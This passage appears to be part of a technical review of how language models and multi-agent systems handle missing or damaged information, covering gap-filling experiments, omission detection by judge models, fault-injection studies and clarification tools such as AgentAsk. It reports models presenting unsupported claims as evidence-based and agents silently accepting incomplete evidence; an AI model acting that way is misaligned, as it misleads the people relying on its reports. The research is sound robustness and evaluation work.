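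Invented content is hard to spot by how well it fits the context, because models are good at producing text that fits. Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, removed one speaker's turns from written dialogues and had Claude Sonnet 4 reconstruct them. Human judges then chose whether the real turn or the invented one suited the context better, without knowing which was which. In 25 dialogues where one speaker was helping the other with a task, a clear majority of judges preferred Claude's version in 56% of cases and the real one in 12%. But on a larger set of such dialogues, GPT-4o rated Claude's reconstructions an average of only 2.59 out of 5 for similarity in meaning to the originals.

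*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) found a related mismatch when 20 open models filled marked gaps in stories and articles. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest, got the highest ratings for qualities such as fluency and coherence, but several larger models stayed closer to the original wording.

Ebert and colleagues also tested telling Claude to write "xxxx" for any specific detail it could not know from the dialogue. On the task dialogues, this raised its score for not inventing details from 3.14 to 4.71 out of 5. It hardly helped on two sets of transcribed speech, where the scores rose from 1.91 to 2.18 and from 1.99 to 2.17. Where the instruction works, the next reader can see that a detail is missing instead of being given an invented one.

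### A habit that an instruction can change

In the experiments by Ebert and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues, the models filled gaps because the researchers told them to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what models do without being told whether to fill gaps. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B a three-part question and reference material that covered either all three parts or only some of them. One question asked whether an overseas degree qualifies for a university course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough.

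Many of the cases suggested a plausible conclusion that the material did not support. In one, the material stated that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their family members have the same right to healthcare as they do. It did not state what the surcharge covers, so it did not establish that healthcare is free for the whole family once the applicant has paid.

Mohammadi ran 30 such cases five times on each model. A third model call judged each part of each answer separately. With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. He then added an instruction that began "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to point out any part the material didn't cover. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama.

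An unsupported claim may still be true, so these percentages do not measure false answers. A member of the public may even want an answer from general knowledge. Such an answer is much less acceptable from a verifier, which must check whether the evidence for this order is there. General knowledge also can't show whether a given customer opened a given parcel.

The instruction had a small drawback, as Llama 3.1 8B now failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Both models also still sometimes overstated the material, for instance by giving 6.5 as the required score when the material gave it only as the score most programmes require. The measured rate of these overstatements depended on the judge. In answers given under the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 found them in 2% of its own covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% of the same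 answers. The drop in gap-filling did not depend on the judge in this way, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 also found a large drop, from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

This is a small pilot with cases written by one person, but another experiment points in the same direction. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes gap-filling as a model presenting text based on its expectations as if it were based on evidence. In a test with 50 questions, three older OpenAI models answered instead of declining, as they should have, in 30% to 50% of cases. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced this to between 0% and 6%, though GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also each declined one of the ten questions they could have answered. In a further test with 100 questions and no evidence, the same instruction made both models abstain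 every time, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 38 questions.

Hintsanen also tested software that blocked poorly supported answers. It checked whether the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly and when the question was reworded, and whether the answer's words appeared in the evidence. When two sources contradicted each other, the software let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because the models picked one source and kept answering from it. Asking a model again is therefore a weak test of whether it guessed, since a model that filled a gap from a strong expectation will probably make the same guess again.

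For gaps like those in Mohammadi's pilot, then, gap-filling is mostly a default that an instruction can change. Both models could usually tell which parts the material covered, and they left the others open when told to. But the question listed the three parts, so the models only had to look for each one in the material. The verifier in the refund case can make a similar check if it has the refund rule in its context, since the rule mentions unopened goods and the report doesn't. If the rule is missing too, or the verifier only has to confirm that the report looks right, the text gives no sign that anything is missing.

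An instruction not to guess helps only when the model detects a gap. In the orders example, it would help with "1?0" but not with "10".

### Gaps that leave no trace

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether models can notice missing content. They removed about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. They then gave each model the complete and shortened versions and asked it to list what was missing. A simple program could do this by comparing the two versions line by line.

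The researchers tested how well 14 models could identify removed text, using the F1 measure, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing items and lists few that aren't missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was second with 69.6%. Both used extra reasoning before answering. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. Code was the hardest material, and no model scored above 40% on it. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

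Reasoning helped only a little, and when models reasoned, they often wrote several times as much text as the document contained. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a bad sign for messages between agents, which may be missing only one line.

Fu and colleagues then put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something, which turned every unmarked gap into a marked one.

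| Model | Average F1, gaps unmarked | Average F1, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

They suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other positions in a text as it processes each new one. A deleted line has no position, so the model can't draw on it. The improvement fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier for any reader, whatever the mechanism.

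AbsenceBench is easier in one important respect than what an agent faces, because the models saw the complete original alongside the shortened version, while an agent verifying a message has only what arrived. However, the results may understate what current models can do, since the tested models date from early 2025 or before and nobody seems to have published scores for models from 2026.

More recent evidence comes from medicine, where AI systems now draft notes of consultations and a second model, called a judge, often checks each note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges notice missing facts. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs they removed a statement, and in 202 they added or altered one. The judge, a GPT model, scored each note separately.

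Across eight versions of the judge, the note with an added or altered statement got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For removed statements, the figure was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. The gap also appeared in the two versions that used a Gemini model. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

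In Fox and colleagues' study, instructing one judge model to look for gaps mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. When it only had to check that the transcript supported everything in the note, it flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the complete ones. When the researchers also told it to check whether anything important was missing, it flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission and 31.8% of the complete ones. An agent with a similar instruction might send many questions about messages that had arrived intact.

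Giving the model something specific to look for did help. In one approach, software had a model list the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to do the same, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. A list of expected facts works roughly like the compulsory fields in a structured report, because the receiver can check for each item and notice when one is missing. Still, even the single prompt missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission.

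## What happened when researchers damaged agents' messages

The tests of gap-filling used one model at a time. In a team, another agent might notice the damage, or the missing fact might reach the agent another way. To find out how often this happens, researchers have injected faults into messages inside whole multi-agent systems. The most detailed results come from Zhou and colleagues.

### The main experiment

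The researchers used 100 tasks from five domains. Three are from WebArena, a test environment of working websites: a shop, a shop's administration pages ("Admin"), and a forum modelled on Reddit. The other two are SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software projects, and TheAgentCompany, where they do office tasks with several steps.

Zhou and colleagues built the agents with AutoGen, a framework for agents that exchange messages, and arranged them in three workflows. *Sequential* is the chain from the refund case. *Flat* adds a direct line from the worker to the decider, which carries a second copy of the worker's evidence. In *Hierarchical*, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, gets the evidence back, and then both checks it and decides. They ran each workflow on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

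A program between sender and receiver could withhold, delay or alter a message without changing the models. It acted at one of three points, which in the refund case would be the request to look up order 4127, the record that the shop's database returns (an *observation*), and the worker's report to the verifier (the evidence handoff). The researchers never disturbed the message that starts the job, because without it the agents may not begin to work together.

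In the main experiment, they ran every task without a fault, with a lost request, and with each of five faults at the evidence handoff, where the message was partial, corrupted, out of date, late or lost. With three repetitions for each workflow and model, this made 18,900 runs. The undamaged runs went through the same program, which forwarded the messages unchanged, so the program itself can't explain any difference. Of the 16,200 planned faults, 318 never took effect, so the results cover 15,882 damaged runs.

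Of these runs, 80.2% failed. In 89.4%, the researchers could trace a change in what a later agent did or accepted, although 1,457 of those runs still succeeded.

The 80.2% figure is specific to this experiment and isn't a measure of general risk. Five of the six faults occurred at the evidence handoff, which is the only route for evidence in the Sequential and Hierarchical workflows. Those two failed almost every time, and Flat failed about half the time. The figure also includes tasks that the agents might have failed anyway, so Zhou and colleagues looked separately at tasks that the same agents had completed without a fault. Sequential and Hierarchical still failed more than 96% of those.

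### Failures with and without warning

The rate at which runs failed varied little with the kind of fault, from 73.4% for late messages to 85.5% for partial ones. But the kind of fault made a large difference to whether anything drew attention to the problem. A *silent failure* is a run that continues after a fault with no immediate error signal and ends in failure. Zhou and colleagues had complete enough records to judge this for 8,335 failures, of which 1,722 (20.7%) were silent.

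| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Partial message at the evidence handoff | 76.2% |
| Corrupted message at the evidence handoff | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date message at the evidence handoff | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

When evidence is lost or late, the receiving software keeps waiting for it until the wait causes a timeout or stops the run. A partial or corrupted message ends the wait, and the software can parse it and pass it on, so only the message's content could then reveal the fault. Mazumder and Lia found the same difference between reported errors and bad data in tool replies.

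Zhou and colleagues don't explain why corruption gave more warning than partial content. One likely reason is that a changed value can contradict something else in the receiver's context, such as an order number in the task, whereas a missing field does not. An out-of-date message probably gives even more warning because it carries an old time or version number, which ordinary software can compare with the one it expects.

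Partial messages made up 69.6% of silent failures, though they were only one of six types of fault. The overall share of 20.7% would therefore change with a different mixture of faults. That figure also leaves out about a third of the failures, whose records were incomplete. The shares for single faults don't depend on the mixture, so they are more useful.

### A right answer that counted as a failure

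One run on the forum tasks illustrates a silent failure. The worker sent its evidence to the verifier, and the researchers' program removed three required fields on the way. The message was still well formed, and the verifier accepted it, although the rules of the test required a rejection. The records contain no sign that any agent or program detected the gap or tried to repair it, and the run ended as a failure even though the agents' answer was correct.

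It counted as a failure because of how Zhou and colleagues scored tasks that depend on evidence. To pass, a run may need both the right answer and the expected evidence, as delivered, to support it. This rule is reasonable because a decider that refuses the refund on order 4127 without learning about the seal is right only by luck, and the same process will refund the next opened parcel. But it means some of the failures in the study had a correct answer, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many. Treating the 85.5% failure rate for partial messages as a rate of wrong answers would therefore overestimate the damage.

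The run also doesn't show that the verifier invented the missing fields. The records show only that it accepted the message. It may have assumed what the fields contained, as the models in the gap-filling tests did, but it may equally have failed to look for them or judged the remaining evidence sufficient. The 76.2% therefore measures how often a failure after a partial message came without warning, not how often agents fill gaps. Measuring gap-filling would require searching the later messages for statements about the removed fields.

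### When the lost information came back

In a second comparison, Zhou and colleagues lost a message at each of the three points in turn and kept only tasks that the agents had completed without a fault. The Admin tasks gave the clearest results. These are the success rates with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
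| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In the administration pages, the agents repeatedly request a page, receive a table, and use it to choose the next request. If one table is lost, a later request may return another with the same information. The records of 110 DeepSeek runs in Sequential and Hierarchical closely fit this explanation. After an observation was lost, 82 runs received a later table, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received no later table, and all failed.

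By the time of the evidence handoff, the loop has finished. None of the 110 matching runs with lost evidence made another tool call, and none succeeded. (Flat did well here because the second copy still reached the decider, which a later section takes up.)

The 82 runs may have recovered without any agent noticing that something was missing, since the loop would have produced further tables anyway. The high success rates in the middle column are therefore evidence about the task and the workflow, but only weak evidence that the agents handle missing messages well.

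In the other domains, which were the forum, SWE-bench and office tasks, the researchers found no later step that collected the lost information again, and every run with a lost request or a lost observation failed. In one such pair of runs, the agents had to identify two book titles. When the request was lost, the worker never looked the titles up, so no agent had them. In the other run, the worker had already found the titles when its report was lost, and Flat's direct line delivered them.

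With the two Qwen models, losing the evidence in an Admin task was just as fatal in Sequential and Hierarchical. After losing an observation, the 9-billion-parameter model still succeeded in about 75% to 79% of runs, and the 27-billion-parameter model in about 35%. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the two models, because each model's rates cover only the tasks it had completed without a fault, which may differ between the models.

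### The same fault in different tasks

Zhou and colleagues also compared partial and corrupted messages across the domains, using only the Flat workflow.

| Domain | Failed with a corrupted message | Failed with a partial message |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| TheAgentCompany | 33.3% | 100% |
| SWE-bench | 3.1% | 100% |

Admin tasks suffered comparatively little from either fault. Between shopping and SWE-bench, the order of the two faults reverses completely.

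The researchers attribute this to how each task uses the information. On the forum, SWE-bench and office tasks, the final decision requires explicit evidence, which a partial message may lack. In the shopping tasks, an agent may already have done the right thing on the website, such as placing the correct order, before the fault alters the evidence used for the final acceptance.

In Flat, the decider receives a second copy of the worker's evidence from before the fault, which would explain why corruption did so little harm on SWE-bench. But it doesn't explain why every run failed when the verifier's version was partial, since the decider had the same intact copy then. The scoring rule is a likely reason. If a run needs complete evidence to count as a success, it can fail for lacking it even when the proposed bug fix is correct. In that case, the 100% failure rate reflects how the test defines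 success more than broken software.

The results also depend on which value the researchers changed and which fields they removed. In the refund case, changing the amount paid affects only the size of the refund, while removing the condition of the seal can change whether the customer gets one. The amount would matter more under a different rule, such as automatic approval below €50. A developer therefore can't take a general ranking of faults from this study and has to work out which facts the next step relies on.

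### Whether stronger models cope better

The three models in this study are small or mid-sized, so a stronger model might have detected more of the damage. Switching between the three made little difference, turning between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures into successes in 1,408 damaged cases that all three models attempted in all three workflows. Iannillo and colleagues likewise found no advantage for the larger of two models when tools failed.

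Neither result settles the matter. Much of the study consists of cases where the evidence is lost and no model could recover it another way. A stronger model could help with partial and corrupted messages, where the damage is detectable, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

Jia and colleagues tested 15 types of fault in three existing multi-agent systems, comparing GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. In MetaGPT, agents with different roles work in a fixed order to write programs, and all post messages to a shared pool. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for correction. In Camel, one agent instructs another that shops on a simulated website. The researchers' *robustness score* is the share of tasks a system still solves when a fault is introduced, out of those it solves without one.

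When researchers replaced a correct fact with a plausible false one in MetaGPT, 45% of tasks survived with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 more often checked what it received against the original task, which it could look up in the shared pool. In Camel, which has no shared pool, GPT-5 had little advantage.

The pool also helped when essential information went missing. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its tasks because later agents could find the missing content in the pool, while Camel kept about 67%. As in the Admin tasks, losing information did less harm when it was still available elsewhere.

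Jia and colleagues instructed Table-Critic's judge to trust the other agent's answers unconditionally, then put errors into those answers. The score was 6% with GPT-5, the stronger model, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answers anyway. Accidental damage to a message would seldom produce such a clear and harmful instruction. But a summary could easily leave out a request to check something, and a model that follows instructions closely may then skip the check.

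Each task ran only once per condition. A system can solve a task once and fail it the next time by chance, so some of the loss may not be due to the fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 38% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 33% with DeepSeek-V3 even without a fault.

### What absorbs a fault before the model sees it

Jia and colleagues call communication faults the least destructive category, with scores above 93%. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but the term covers different faults in the two studies. Jia and colleagues use it for repeated messages, messages that circulate endlessly, and messages sent to agents that don't need them. These faults add messages without removing or changing the content that an agent needs. False facts and lost information, which Jia and colleagues list under other headings, are closer to the message faults discussed here, and they did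 much more damage. Jia and colleagues also ran the communication tests only on MetaGPT, the one system of the three with a communication component that they could disturb.

MetaGPT withstood the extra messages because its software removes duplicates, breaks cycles and delivers only the messages an agent has subscribed to. Jia and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a system can tolerate a fault. These safeguards belong to the *rule* level, where fixed program logic acts the same way whatever the model does. At the *mechanism* level, the system's structure helps, for instance through automatic retries, a second route or a loop in which one agent reviews another's work. At the *prompt* level, the agents' instructions keep them to their roles. At the *reasoning* level, the model itself has to detect that something is wrong.

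Faults with a recognisable form seldom reach the reasoning level. When the researchers gave a tool call a wrong name, format or argument, mechanisms such as retries responded in at least 85% of cases, and whenever they responded, they corrected the immediate error. More than 61% of those runs went on to complete the task. Correcting the error does not guarantee completion, because a repair can come too late or leave other effects of the fault in place.

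Rules and retries mostly don't catch plausible false statements, because these have no recognisable form. Jia and colleagues counted the reasoning level as active in 100% of such cases, but the agents can't have detected every false statement, since MetaGPT still lost more than half of its tasks. The logs showed that when information was missing, some agents looked it up elsewhere, while others reconstructed it, worked around it, or carried on as though it didn't matter. Because there were so many logs, the researchers used GPT-5 to classify them, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample.

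### Cut-off and empty replies from the model

A model's reply can also be damaged one step earlier, between the service that runs the model and the agent that uses it. AgentChaos, a testing tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, intercepts these replies. It can replace a reply with a server error, delay it until it times out, empty it, cut it off at 30% of its length, scramble its characters or put it into the wrong format.

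An agent's message consists largely of its model's replies, so a cut-off reply can become a partial message to the next agent. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the worker had written a complete report and could have sent it again. But when the fault is in the model's reply, the sender never had the complete text, so resending the message would only repeat the gap.

The project's web page, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, reports tests with 65 variants of these faults. They include single faults, faults on every call, and combinations. This is how many percentage points four systems lost on average on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

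| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Seed 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (agents in a fixed chain) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (agents debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (agents converse) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (agents revise their work repeatedly) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder, a fixed chain, lost the most with all four models, by a wide margin. In these tests a fixed chain was much more fragile than the alternatives, and none of the models made up for it. The figures don't support the page's broader conclusion that the design of a system determines its robustness and the model doesn't. That conclusion relies on the ranking being identical for all four models, but the order of the other three systems changed with the model. EvoMAC lost least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and second most with each of the other models.

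When every call had a fault, the designs differed much less in performance, and scores fell by up to 62 points. Combined faults lowered MapCoder's score by as much as 86 points. Zhou and colleagues applied one kind of fault per run, so their experiment provides little evidence about what happens when several kinds occur together.

Server errors and timeouts did less harm than one might expect because the systems detected them and tried again. Cut-off replies caused the largest losses because they look like valid output and pass from agent to agent. Zhou and colleagues also found that partial messages fail silently, using different systems, tasks and models. Some of these losses should be avoidable, since model services normally return a field giving the reason a reply ended, which software can check to detect replies that reached their length limit.

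### Finding the fault afterwards

A silent failure leaves the developer with a wrong result and no error message. According to AgentChaos, attempts to identify the cause from an agent's output were right for only 4.3% of cut-off replies. Across all faults, fixed rules identified about 52% and a language model about 47%. Developers tend to blame cut-off replies on the model's ability because all they see is a poor answer. They may then pay for a stronger model when the problem is a length limit.

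Comparing a damaged run with an undamaged one makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues built a tool for this, llmmas-otel, and describe it in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026). It can inject faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and it records both runs in the same format so that a developer can line them up step by step. The developer still has to compare them by hand, since the tool doesn't yet pick out the differences or suggest a cause.

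In real use, developers have no undamaged run to compare with. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides a test for this harder situation, with 275 recorded runs of five systems. Some runs have no fault, and the others cover ten types of injected fault, including requests between agents that are late or go to the wrong agent. The researchers removed every trace of the injection from the records, so a diagnostic method has to work from the kind of evidence a developer would have.

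### Which missing content does the most harm

Zhou and colleagues removed fields that their tasks required. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, removed different kinds of content to see which ones agents depend on. They ran teams of three agents for three rounds on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and the behaviour of short programs. The agents in each team worked in sequence, debated, or revised their answers together. Each team used one of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

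GPT-4o sorted every sentence of the agents' messages into one of five categories: an answer, reasoning, verification of that reasoning, a reference to another agent's message, or a statement that the answer had not changed. The researchers then repeated the runs, each time replacing the text in one category with a mask symbol. Because the agents could see where text was missing, the results may understate the harm from unmarked gaps. As a control, the researchers masked random stretches of similar length, which mostly changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

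Chun and Ahmed conclude that reasoning and verification matter most. The evidence for reasoning is fairly good, since removing it turned 5.7% of all cases from right to wrong, the most of any category. References came second at 4.8%. The harm was concentrated in teams that worked in sequence with assigned roles, where accuracy in mathematics fell by up to 18.6 points. In some other teams, removing reasoning made almost no difference or even helped.

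The evidence that verification helps is weaker. Removing it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but average accuracy rose in at least four of the six combinations of model and subject.

The largest reported drops came from removing references (38.7 points) and statements that the answer was unchanged (33.0 points), each in a single set-up. However, the reported figures can't be used to rank the categories. In one set-up, removing references reportedly lowered accuracy by 31 points, but references appeared in only 0.09% of messages. That is about six messages at most across 706 questions, too few to change a third of the answers. One reported gain would raise accuracy from 34.9% to 105.3%. Perhaps the researchers calculated these changes only for the few questions where the category occurred.

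Removing the answers from agents' messages often improved the result, by as much as 17.7 points in mathematics. Chun and Ahmed suggest that repeated answers are redundant. Another possible explanation is that an agent with no earlier answer to adopt has to solve the problem itself, in which case a partial message occasionally helps.

To restore missing content, the researchers developed a method called CARA (Category-Aware Recovery Augmentation). It prompts every agent to include reasoning and verification in its message, and every agent after the first to also refer to an earlier message. It then checks each message and, if something is missing, returns it to the agent that wrote it for revision, up to three times.

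When removing content had turned a right answer wrong, CARA produced a correct answer in 48% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the model and subject, and in 86% with the best set-up. The teams could answer these questions when their messages were intact, so the method mostly restored answers that had been lost. It also corrected 4% to 30% of the cases that the teams had got wrong even with complete messages, though some of those might have come right on any second attempt. Chun and Ahmed applied CARA only to failed cases, so they couldn't observe whether it spoils answers that were already right.

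CARA resembles the lists of expected facts that helped the medical judges find omissions, but its list is general, so in the refund case it would send back a report that gave no reasoning and accept a well-argued one that never mentioned the seal.

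## When agents ask for clarification

CARA returns a message to its sender when a check finds part of it missing. A receiving agent can also question the sender on its own initiative by sending a *clarification request* before acting on the message. For order 4127, the verifier would only have had to ask the worker about the seal.

### How people repair misunderstandings

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how speaker and listener cooperate until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose, a process they call *grounding*. After the speaker says something, the listener has to give some evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a fitting answer. In one recorded conversation, a speaker asks whether a woman and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". In Clark and Brennan's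 view, he had not managed to ask his question until she understood it, even though he had already said the words.

A listener may believe that she didn't notice anyone speaking, that she noticed but didn't catch the words, that she caught the words but not the meaning, or that she understood. Her reaction depends on which of these she believes. A verifier that receives half a word can detect that something is missing. But if nothing in the text shows the gap, it treats the report as understood and has no reason to ask for clarification.

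A listener who notices a problem can be more or less specific about it. If the listener asks only "What?", the speaker knows that something went wrong but not which part, and has to repeat everything. "Do we have a what?" identifies the part that got lost. With "Have a car?", the listener proposes a reading that the speaker can confirm in one word. The verifier can likewise send "Please resend the report", "What was the condition of the seal?" or "Was the seal intact?" The more specific questions save the worker effort, but the verifier can ask them only if it already knows where the gap is. The last one also reveals the answer the verifier expects, which is risky if the worker tends to confirm whatever it is asked.

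Clark and Brennan explain much of this behaviour by the principle of *least collaborative effort*: people try to minimise their combined work. A speaker may therefore give a rough description and let the listener query it, because a perfect description would take longer than the query. Speakers also prefer to correct their own mistakes, since a correction started by the listener usually takes extra turns. A message fault often rules out self-correction. The worker sent a complete report and has no reason to correct it, so the verifier has to start the repair.

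People also want stronger evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man who hates waiting alone in public places and so will want strong evidence that his friend has understood where and when to meet.

### When a question is worth its cost

For an agent, this can be written as a rule. If *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

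*p* × *L* > *c*

If an agent that reads the damaged order "1?0" as 150 has about a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong delivery costs €500, guessing has an expected loss of €50. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The cost of asking includes the model calls for the question and answer, and any harm from the delay, such as missing the day's last delivery van. If a wrong delivery costs only €5, the limit falls to 50 cents.

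The formula assumes that asking always gets the right answer. If the sender can give the right answer only half the time, asking removes only half of the expected loss, and the limit in the first example falls from €50 to €25.

The rule can fail in two ways. In one, the agent doesn't notice the gap, so it never weighs whether to ask. This is the usual problem with unmarked gaps, which models often overlooked in the tests by Fu and colleagues and by Fox and colleagues.

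An agent may notice that something could be wrong with a message but misjudge how likely that is. Suppose the chance of an error is 10% and the error would lose €500, so an answer is worth €50. An agent that puts the chance at 2% will pay no more than €10 for that answer, and will guess whenever asking costs between €10 and €50. An agent that puts the chance at 30% may overpay, spending up to €150. Even a careful agent can be far off, because it seldom knows how often the software damages messages.

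The two failures need different remedies. Better confidence estimates don't help an agent that hasn't noticed information is missing. A list of required facts can help it notice, but it still needs a way to decide which missing facts to ask about.

### How often agents fail to ask

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, compiled MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. One is that an agent doesn't ask for clarification when the information it has is unclear or incomplete.

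Human experts developed the categories by closely reading about 150 records of runs. A language model then applied the categories to a larger collection, with more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks in the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of the failure labels, close to the 7% it would have if all 14 categories were equally common. One run can have several labels, so this figure doesn't measure the share of runs in which agents should have asked and didn't. It probably also misses some cases, because a gap that left no trace in the message is as hard for someone labeling the record to notice as it was for the agent. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, so the share may be different today.

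One of Cemri and colleagues' cases comes from AppWorld, a test in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. The supervisor needed an agent to log in to a phone service. The phone agent had information about the format of the username but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't ask what the service required. The login failed, and so did the task. Cemri and colleagues use this case to illustrate a different category, withholding information. Either agent could have prevented the failure with one sentence, the phone agent by reporting the requirement or the supervisor by asking about it. The developers had told the app agents to ask the supervisor when necessary, but a general permission to ask is evidently not enough if an agent doesn't recognise when to ask.

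The systems in MAST mostly share a workspace, so an agent that doesn't ask may still come across the missing fact. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classes failure to ask as a more acute problem among agents that work for different people or organisations and keep their information private. It also lists related failures in which the agent does ask, including a "misdirected request" and filing a result while a request is still outstanding.

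### AgentAsk: a separate agent that asks

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a separate module, AgentAsk, to decide whether to ask for clarification, instead of leaving that decision to the receiving agent. AgentAsk is a small language model that reads each message passed between agents and either lets it through or asks a short question first.

To find out what it should look for, they had experts label the messages in 824 records of multi-agent runs. The experts sorted the errors into four types:

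| Error type | What is wrong with the message | Share of errors | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | A necessary detail is missing | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption | A wrong fact, unit or structure passes for a correct one | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | A name or symbol no longer means the same thing to both agents | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The task has gone to an agent without the right skill | 6.8% | 49.5% |

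The last column comes from later tests of AgentAsk. It counts an error as settled if no further question was needed at that handoff, even if the answer was wrong.

In AgentAsk, "signal corruption" means a mistake by the sender, not damage in transit. In one example problem, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent working out how many pages were left subtracted a quarter of the whole book for Tuesday and was about to pass on "50 pages left". AgentAsk asked it whether the quarter referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected the figure to 60.

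In one example of a data gap, an agent planning a short program for palindromes, which are texts that read the same backwards, was going to check the first letter without allowing for an empty text. AgentAsk asked whether the program should handle that case separately. In an example of a capability gap, an "economist" agent answered "2 years" when asked how much a tree had grown, and AgentAsk suggested passing the calculation to an agent that could do it.

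At each handoff, AgentAsk takes as input the user's request or the current subtask, the names of the sender and receiver, the message, and a little of the recent exchange. It first chooses one of the four error types or "none". If it chooses an error type, it picks an agent to ask and writes the question. In the training examples, that agent is always the sender or the receiver, but the instructions also allow it to choose another agent on the team. The answer goes into the message before the receiver continues.

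AgentAsk's training has two stages. First, a stronger model goes through recorded handoffs and decides for each one whether to ask a question, whom to ask, and what to ask. AgentAsk learns to imitate these decisions. Imitation doesn't teach it what a question achieves, so the second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which AgentAsk tries out decisions and receives rewards. It gets +1 for a question that makes a further one unnecessary, −1 for a question that doesn't, and 0 for not asking. It loses points for asking several questions in quick succession and gains some for keeping to the required format. The final result of the task also counts, and its weight increases as training goes on. Including the result is essential because the other rewards never penalise AgentAsk for staying silent when it should have asked.

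The formal aim is to maximise expected task success while keeping the expected cost of questions within a budget. This is close to the cost rule, except that the limit applies to all questions together.

Lin and colleagues tested AgentAsk in four multi-agent frameworks on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The working agents used GPT-4o mini, and AgentAsk used Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the framework. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, they rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

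AgentAsk was much cheaper than GPT-5. In the three frameworks with detailed figures, AgentAsk increased cost by 3% to 10% and running time by 3% to 19%, while GPT-5 increased cost by 18% to 44% and running time by 21% to 40%. AgentAsk's delay exceeded 10% in 5 of the 15 combinations of framework and test, although the summary of the work reports it as below 10%.

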